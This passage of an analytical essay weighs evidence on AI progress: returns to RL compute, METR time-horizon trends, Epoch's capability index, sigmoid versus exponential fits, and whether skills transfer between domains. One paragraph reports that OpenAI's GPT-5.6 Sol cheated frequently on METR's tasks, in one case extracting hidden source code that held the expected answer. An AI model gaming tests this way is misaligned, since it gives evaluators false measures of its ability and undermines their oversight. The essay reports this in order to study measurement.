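A grade carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At a 2% pass rate, near the lower limit that developers of RL environments accept, it carries about 0.14 bits. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. But graders can also give partial credit, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a blog comment. The argument makes it plausible that RL needs a lot of compute, but we can't derive an exponent from it.

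### RL experiments with published numbers

Other researchers have since measured how RL scales, and they left the numbers on the axes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

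R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

This looks like a much better return than Ord's, at least for a while, though the two results describe different things. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for their best recipe in one set of runs, so the climb takes only about four times the compute. Ord's climb, which takes 10,000 times the compute, would correspond to a B of 0.3 if the ceiling were 100%. But the steep curve follows a single model on problems like those it trained on, and more compute adds almost nothing as that model nears its own ceiling, whereas Ord's line runs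 across two models.

To keep improving their models, developers have to raise the ceiling, and some ways of doing so take much more compute than others. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, though learning was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, but larger models take more compute to pretrain. RL compute alone therefore explains less of the progress in RL than a single straight line suggests.

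Other studies fit different curves. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The models' error rate on test problems fell as a power law in RL compute. Larger models learned more efficiently, but this advantage leveled off above about 32 billion parameters. Reusing each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss in performance, which matters if problems cost hundreds of dollars each.

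In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, which made it practical to test 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the score, as the steady-gains view predicts. But that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games, growing roughly with the logarithm of the pretraining data. A smaller test on mathematics, with a language model of 1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

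Ord's table shows how much of each kind of compute a gain requires, considered separately, and leaves out this interaction. If developers increase pretraining data and RL compute together, each tenfold increase in RL compute could produce a larger gain than the last, so progress could speed up for a time. Shen and colleagues describe the pattern as local, and it weakens as models approach the maximum score on a test. Their models were also tiny by commercial standards.

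*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the curves. The researchers fitted a straight line in log compute and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both curves fitted extremely well and were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The run trained on mathematics kept closer to the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and code flattened out, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

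So a good fit to past data doesn't show whether gains will stay steady or run out, even over the next doubling of compute. Ord's claim that RL can't deliver another GPT generation relies on extending the trend across six more orders of magnitude, and nobody has published a test over anything close to that range.

### Whether small gains in reliability compound

One reply accepts diminishing returns on short tasks but says that they hide rapid progress on long ones. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it can complete half the time:

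n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, even though the length of task the model can do has grown tenfold.

This doesn't refute Ord by itself. When errors are rare, the task length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell only as compute to the power −0.05, that would again take a million times the compute. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year and nothing else helped, errors per step would have to fall roughly as effective compute to the power −0.5 to match that pace, an exponent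 ten times as large as Kaplan's. Either these errors fall far faster with compute than next-token loss does, or something else, such as longer reasoning, accounts for much of the gain.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the compounding argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them look up some words at each turn and add the numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where small models were almost perfect on a single turn. This supports the claim that short tests miss real progress.

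But the errors weren't independent. Accuracy fell as the run went on, and models made more mistakes when the record already contained some. Letting the model reason before answering fixed this, but making it larger didn't.

Ord has used a similar model for real work, with a constant chance of failure in each minute that the task would take a person. If a system can do 70-minute tasks half the time, the model predicts that it can do one-minute tasks 99% of the time. Ord now thinks Gus Hamilton has shown fairly convincingly that the chance of failure per minute declines as tasks get longer. Tremlett and Ord note that, as a result, Hamilton's estimates of the task length that systems can do with 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and that the data hardly constrain them.

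The failure rate can fall as tasks go on even if systems get no more careful, because the hard tasks fail early and mostly easy ones remain. Suppose half of all tasks have steps that succeed 99.9% of the time, and the other half have steps that succeed 90% of the time. Using the average of 94.95%, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 13 steps, but the true figure is about 32. The formula also fails for a system that can notice and undo its own mistakes, since one wrong step no longer ruins the task. The compounding argument shows that small gains can matter a great deal, but the exact multiples hold only if every step has the same chance of success and any mistake ruins the task, as the formula assumes.

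### Whether value grows faster than cost

The other reply is economic. In a February 2025 post called "Three Observations", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman accepted that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he claimed that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

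If intelligence I is the logarithm of resources C, and value grows exponentially with I, then

value = e^(gI) = C^g

for some constant g. With g = 1, doubling the resources doubles the value. With g below 1, value grows more slowly than cost, even though it is exponential in intelligence. Altman's claim is stronger than any fixed g, because value that grows faster than exponentially with I would eventually outpace every power of C. The post gives no data for it.

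OpenAI later published graphs that might serve as evidence. They show its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year, which at face value gives g = 1. Revenue would then keep pace with compute, but it wouldn't grow faster than exponentially. Ord doubts that the graphs show even this. In his discussion with forum readers, he found the match suspiciously perfect and suggested that revenue growth mostly drove compute growth, by paying for it, rather than the reverse. Revenue also depends on competition, prices and how many people haven't yet signed up. He didn't believe that if OpenAI had bought ten times the compute in one of those years, its revenue would also have grown tenfold.

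Ben West, another forum participant, asked what longer tasks are worth. If an employer pays people a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, so doubling the time horizon can't justify more than doubling the cost. Ord suspects that the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of their tasks. But West thought the constant wage was an implausible simplification. A system that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can only do each half separately, if nobody has to supervise the handover.

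In at least one clear case, better scores didn't bring matching value. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it improved as the scaling laws predict, yet OpenAI discontinued it. A single product can fail for many reasons, including its price, but GPT-4.5 shows that value doesn't automatically accelerate with capability.

Ord himself thinks financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures. *The Scaling Paradox* explains the early enthusiasm for scaling by arguing that even a terrible exchange rate between compute and quality could be worth accepting if the result might replace more than half of human labor. This argument requires a very valuable level of capability that companies can reach before money, electricity or chips run out, but it doesn't require value to rise faster than exponentially at every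 step.

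## The case that capability itself is growing exponentially

Progress can be fast even if it is expensive. Those who think AI capability is growing exponentially usually grant that spending is too. Their evidence for growth in capability is that the length of the software tasks AI models can do has doubled repeatedly since 2019, and the doublings seem to be coming closer together. METR and Epoch AI supply most of the data. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, draw some of the boldest conclusions from it.

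### METR's record since 2019

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
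| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

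The last row postdates METR's March correction. METR (2026) explains that its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, and the resulting flatter curves overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 293. If horizons double every four months, even the largest cut, 20%, equals only about six weeks of progress, so the mistake had little effect on the overall trend.

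The doubling time depends much more on where the fit begins:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A pure exponential would have the same doubling time in every window. The measured doubling time more than halves as the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024, so the long-run trend of doubling every seven months is too slow for recent models. But the shortest window contains few models, and changing the tasks can change the result substantially. The enlarged suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

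Later estimates put the doubling time close to four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling "roughly every four months", and the AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months in April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives tenfold growth a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This reasoning is close to Ord's.

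Part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from measuring capability by time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is unusually easy, and models did so between late 2023 and early 2025. However, the pace didn't drop after that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a year later, the horizon grew 12-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. Lee (2026) warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact, because the interval around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is so wide. If the true horizon was at the bottom of that interval, the doubling time over the year was about five months, still faster than the long-run trend.

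Forecasts based on the long-run trend have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that by early March Opus 4.6 had made the forecast look much too conservative, even though she didn't take its 12-hour horizon literally.

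### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI's index shows a similar speed-up in different units. The best score rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and found that the best fit put the break between them in April 2024. After the break, scores rose by about 15 points a year, 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year before it.

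A fit with a break always matches the data at least as well as a fit without one, so later results are a better test. Epoch AI's data ended in December 2025. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, so it has continued to follow the steeper line.

The time horizon doubles with roughly every 5 points on the ECI, so a gain of 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. These are close to METR's long-run and recent figures, respectively. The two series aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI fitted the conversion to METR's horizons, but the ECI draws on many benchmarks that METR doesn't use.

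The index's yearly gains grew once, in 2024, and then stayed near 15 points (Epoch AI's own figure for the period since September 2024 is 14). Its growth is therefore still linear, though steeper than before, because exponential growth would make the yearly gains keep growing. Measured in hours, however, the same gains are exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up a second time. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The earlier rate already includes the faster progress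 after early 2024. If the index's slope keeps nearly doubling, horizons are growing faster than exponentially.

This result depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule that out. METR itself allows for anything between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the second bend is much harder for outsiders to verify than the first.

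Two other series point toward fast growth. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) finds recent models above the earlier trend on hacking tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, a time horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly every task in the suite.

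### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project argues that each doubling of the time horizon may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can do a month-long software project already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, and needs to learn little more for a two-month project. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks could require a larger change, relative to what the system can already do.

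Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it. All the doublings together then take

T + Tq + Tq² + … = T / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes 4 months (T = 4) and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before (q = 0.9), ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon means that the success rate no longer falls below one half, however long the task is. Skilled people come close to this on some projects, given enough time. An exponential curve never reaches an infinite horizon, so if AI systems are to match people at every length of task, the curve must eventually become steeper than any exponential.

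That doesn't show when the trend will steepen. METR compared how well an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fit the data for models released up to March 2025. The exponential fit much better. Most of the apparent speed-up came later, so the comparison is out of date.

On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for AI, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time above 30 minutes. If longer tasks needed fewer and fewer new skills, the curve would flatten at the long end. But the argument is mainly about projects of weeks and months, and no task in the suite they used takes a person more than 30 hours, or about four working days, so it remains a reasonable conjecture for those longer projects.

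### Whether the exponential is an early S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can be the start of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that speeds up until an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a sigmoid fits METR's data about as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point of the fitted curve was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

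The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the sigmoid. They chose its parameters to minimize errors in minutes, so the latest models influence the fit most. On METR's original estimates, a 20% error is 28 minutes for GPT-5 but only about one minute for GPT-4. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives both errors equal weight. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models outside the data used to fit it.

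A little algebra shows why the two shapes are so hard to separate. A sigmoid with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection date t₀ is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Well before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The sigmoid divided by that exponential equals

1 − h/K

The sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential when the horizon is at 10% of its ceiling, and a factor of two below it when the horizon is at half its ceiling. METR's interval for a single model often spans a factor of two in each direction, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart from one measurement, even halfway to the ceiling. A series of models gives more information, partly because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error. But METR declines to fit a sigmoid, because with only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates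 of the ceiling.

The same formula lets us test Ge and colleagues' simple curve, because the curve's ceiling is twice its horizon at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 in August. The curve must therefore have been near 115 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, reached 4.8 hours on that suite, though with a very wide interval. Even if the ceiling rises by 55%, as GPT-5's score did on the enlarged suite, it is only about six hours. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours and Mythos at least 16, so horizons did not plateau at the level the curve implied.

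Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which has held up longer. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the abilities of the base model and one for reasoning, the technique that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The inflection point is November 2024 for base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Because the two multiply, a new technology can keep overall growth looking exponential while an older one levels off. The projection stays close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR still found exponential improvement on tasks that a computer can check in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That counts against an immediate plateau, but a few months is too short a time to judge whether growth is levelling off slowly.

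Under this second model, exponential progress ends unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that this is the wrong baseline because a steady trend already includes breakthroughs. Every few months developers find something that looks to them like a huge advance, and together these advances produce the straight line on the chart. Without them, progress would have slowed. Extrapolating the past trend therefore means forecasting that new advances will keep arriving at about the old rate.

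He was arguing against people who expected better RL environments to push progress above the trend. The same reasoning applies to people who expect progress to fall below the trend as gains from the last breakthrough run out. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives an example from METR's data, which stayed surprisingly smooth while developers moved from larger pretraining runs to RL.

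Greenblatt says advances arrive steadily because the effort behind them has grown exponentially, but that they could still peter out. He also counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that pushed progress above the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, generative pretraining. His default expectation may have been too cautious lately. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. If Ord is right that budgets can't keep multiplying, the growth in effort behind the steady advances will weaken.

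### Where METR's tasks run out

METR locates a model's horizon by finding tasks it can do and tasks it can't. The best models now fail few of METR's tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the lengths of the rest. It expects 80% of such estimates to fall within a factor of four of the true time.

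This problem predates the latest models. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that decided the 2025 comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours.

METR also estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon using other reasonable analysis choices. Leaving out the public tasks reduces the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. Adjusting for noise in the task lengths gives 7.6 hours, and doing both gives 5.3. This variation seems to be a serious problem for the measurement but much less so for the trend, because at one doubling every four months, the difference between 12 hours and 7 is about three months of progress. Such errors matter most for claims about a sudden acceleration, which depend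 on the last few data points.

Decisions about how to score cheating can matter far more. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Other benchmarks suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

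The 50% threshold flatters the models too. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR derives the 80% figure from the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The smaller β is, the shallower the curve and the wider the gap between the two horizons. A few careless failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. Alternative curves can raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%, so the real gap is probably smaller than the official one.

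A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between individual tasks. On tasks that take a person from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. For an employer who needs reliability, the length of tasks a model can handle therefore grows exponentially at a similar rate, but it is several doublings behind the 50% horizon.

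### Software and other work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers this choice of tasks a fatal flaw, because they involve no other people or agents, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and resources are seldom scarce. He also criticizes METR for basing its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR agrees that its tasks are limited in these ways, and has found that models do much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The sample is less of a problem for the growth rate, because a constant error in the human times doesn't affect it.

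Time horizons are also growing on tasks other than METR's own. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR compared several fields and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizons for two kinds of work double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and a horizon that is a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings to reach the same length.

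For its November update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, so the trend on checkable tasks may not carry over to work like this.

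Some of the best data on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates coding agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. This horizon is far below METR's figures for leading models, but it doubled about every five months.

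At 80% reliability, the same curves give only about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Naam similarly finds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. The rough curves suggest how both sides can be right, since the length of tasks that agents sometimes complete can grow quickly while the length they complete reliably grows slowly. However, the 80% figures come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data. OpenAI also cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

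## Does learning one skill make the next one cheaper?

People rarely learn a skill from nothing. Someone who drives a car can learn to drive a van in an afternoon, and an accountant who knows one country's tax code picks up another faster than a beginner would. Researchers use the term "transfer" when training an AI model on some tasks improves its performance on a task it didn't train on. Without transfer, developers have to pay to train a model on each skill separately. If models do benefit from earlier training, the marginal cost of a skill could fall as developers add more, and covering nearly every skill could cost far less than Millidge, Patel and Reed expect.

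### The reply to the expert-systems argument

Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compared today's training to expert systems. A commenter on the essay offered the opposite hypothesis, in which AI companies look for economically valuable skills that their models lack, build data and environments for those skills, include them in the next big training run, and then repeat the process. The commenter grants that such a system would learn far less efficiently than a human brain, but thinks it might still automate most jobs within a decade or so.

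This part of the reply depends only on money and time, but the commenter also raised the possibility of transfer. They thought models were already generalizing somewhat to tasks they hadn't practiced, citing Claude's improvement at Pokémon, supposedly without any training on it. After enough varied training, new tasks might need less and less extra practice, until a model could learn them from a few examples as people do. The commenter called this "escape velocity" and added that AI could help run the pipeline or speed up the search for a better way of learning.

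The commenter gave this hypothesis substantial weight but was not sure of it, and asked for measurements of how much it would cost to give every major job the attention that mathematics and coding now get, and how fast that cost will fall. The commenter also asked how far models already generalize, and whether they generalize further as they get smarter and train on more varied material. Another participant had become more doubtful over the previous year, because a project is more than a set of tasks, so a company could train a model on every task in a job without getting a model that can do the job.

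Claude has since finished the Pokémon game. According to *on getting unstuck*, Claude's memory, spatial reasoning and ability to avoid tunnel vision improved gradually until they were just good enough, with no single breakthrough. Some of the improvement came from scaffolding, such as a tool for saving screenshots. Memory and spatial reasoning are useful for many tasks, so this fits the idea of transfer. But Anthropic may also have trained Claude on other long computer tasks that require the same abilities, and an outsider can't tell how similar those tasks were to the game.

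If learning one skill doesn't help a model learn the next, the data requirements for automation look enormous. One objection to rapid automation is that models would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) counts this among the most compelling objections of its kind. It concludes that data bottlenecks will slow progress but probably won't stop it from accelerating.

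### When transfer changes the shape of the cost

Transfer can make skills cheaper on average without making each one cheaper than the last. Suppose a model has 100 skills and needs 10,000. Without transfer, the developer has to pay to train the other 9,900. If training one skill also brings two others up to standard, the developer has to pay to train only 3,300. That cuts the total cost by two-thirds, but the last round of training still adds three skills, the same number as the first.

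Now suppose that each purchase adds skills equal to 1% of those the model already has. The first adds one skill, and a purchase made when the model has 5,000 skills adds 50. After k purchases,

skills = 100 × 1.01^k

and the model reaches 10,000 skills after about 463 purchases. In this case the marginal cost keeps falling. The numbers are invented, but they show why the commenter's last question matters most. A fixed amount of transfer reduces the cost by a constant factor, whereas escape velocity requires the reach of each purchase to widen as the model learns more.

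### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in human intelligence tests and used the term "general factor" for what the tests have in common. The ECI relies on a similar pattern when it reduces each model's benchmark results to a single number.

Scores on different skills can be correlated without any transfer between them, so this correlation doesn't establish transfer. Suppose three companies spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on mathematics training, and each spends the same amount on legal training. Each tenfold increase in spending on a skill adds 10 points to that skill's score and nothing to the other's. The mathematics and law scores would be perfectly correlated across the three companies, because the companies that spent more on one also spent more on the other. To find out whether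 mathematics training helps with law, someone has to train a model on mathematics alone.

Benchmarks also mostly cover skills that developers train for. Millidge compares recent gains to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child drilled for an exam since birth will outscore a child of equal aptitude who grew up in the jungle, but will probably know less about the jungle. He suspects that Llama 2 still beats the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests. A general factor found in benchmarks may therefore not extend to skills developers haven't trained for.

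In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan look for observations that could decide between their views. Narayanan thinks AI systems will often have to learn from work inside real organizations, which limits how fast they can improve. He says significant generalization from games to open-ended tasks would count strongly against his view. Cotra thinks such transfer is a good test but hard to measure, because outsiders don't know what a model trained on.

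Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2, only partly solve this. Once developers know what kind of puzzle to expect, they can generate thousands of similar ones and train on them. A higher score could then reflect either a better ability to handle new problems or practice on similar puzzles.

### Training on mathematics alone

Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training data. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy used RL, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written. These are the average scores, in percent, on four tests of each kind:

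| Tests | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (conversation, instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL copy's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

RL on mathematics seems to have helped almost everywhere, while imitation badly damaged the model's ability to do simpler things. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by RL usually improved in other fields too, while those trained by imitation often got worse. Imitation also changed the model's internal activity more than RL did. If a developer adds a skill by imitation, the marginal cost may include repairing the skills that the training damaged.

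However, much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one test. The planning score rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69% in every trained copy, whether it learned by RL or imitation. The original model, which had only been through pretraining, probably often failed to give its answers in a usable form, since mathematics practice is unlikely to have taught that much planning. On the other three reasoning tests, RL added 9.5 points on average, against 26 in mathematics, which is still substantial transfer but much less than the table suggests.

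Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 models on 16 benchmarks before and after RL training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One model trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points there and 1.7 elsewhere, while a coding model gained about 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

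Different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions and give coherent answers before RL, so RL couldn't raise scores on unrelated tests just by teaching those abilities. Their results are probably more relevant to a developer adding one more skill to a finished product.

Because the 18 models had trained on different mixtures of data, Hu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, code, or questions that need specialized knowledge. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge questions did help with mathematics and code, but it transferred poorly from one knowledge field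 to another. The pattern held with a different RL algorithm, longer training and another starting model.

This result weakens the hope that developers can train on mathematics and code, which are easy to grade, and get the skills needed in the rest of the economy at little extra cost. The fields that need the most expensive experts seem to gain the least from training on mathematics and code. But the models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters, and the controlled experiment used models of 1.5 and 3 billion, so transfer in the largest commercial models could be better.

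Even within mathematics, transfer depends more on the method of solution than on the topic. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) combined two topics with two methods. The problems were in probability or combinatorics, and solving them meant either finding a quantity that never changes or counting the same thing in two ways. The researchers then tested whether a model was better prepared for a given kind of problem by examples with the same topic or examples with the same method. They repeated the test with a second set of topics and methods. Examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and both sets.

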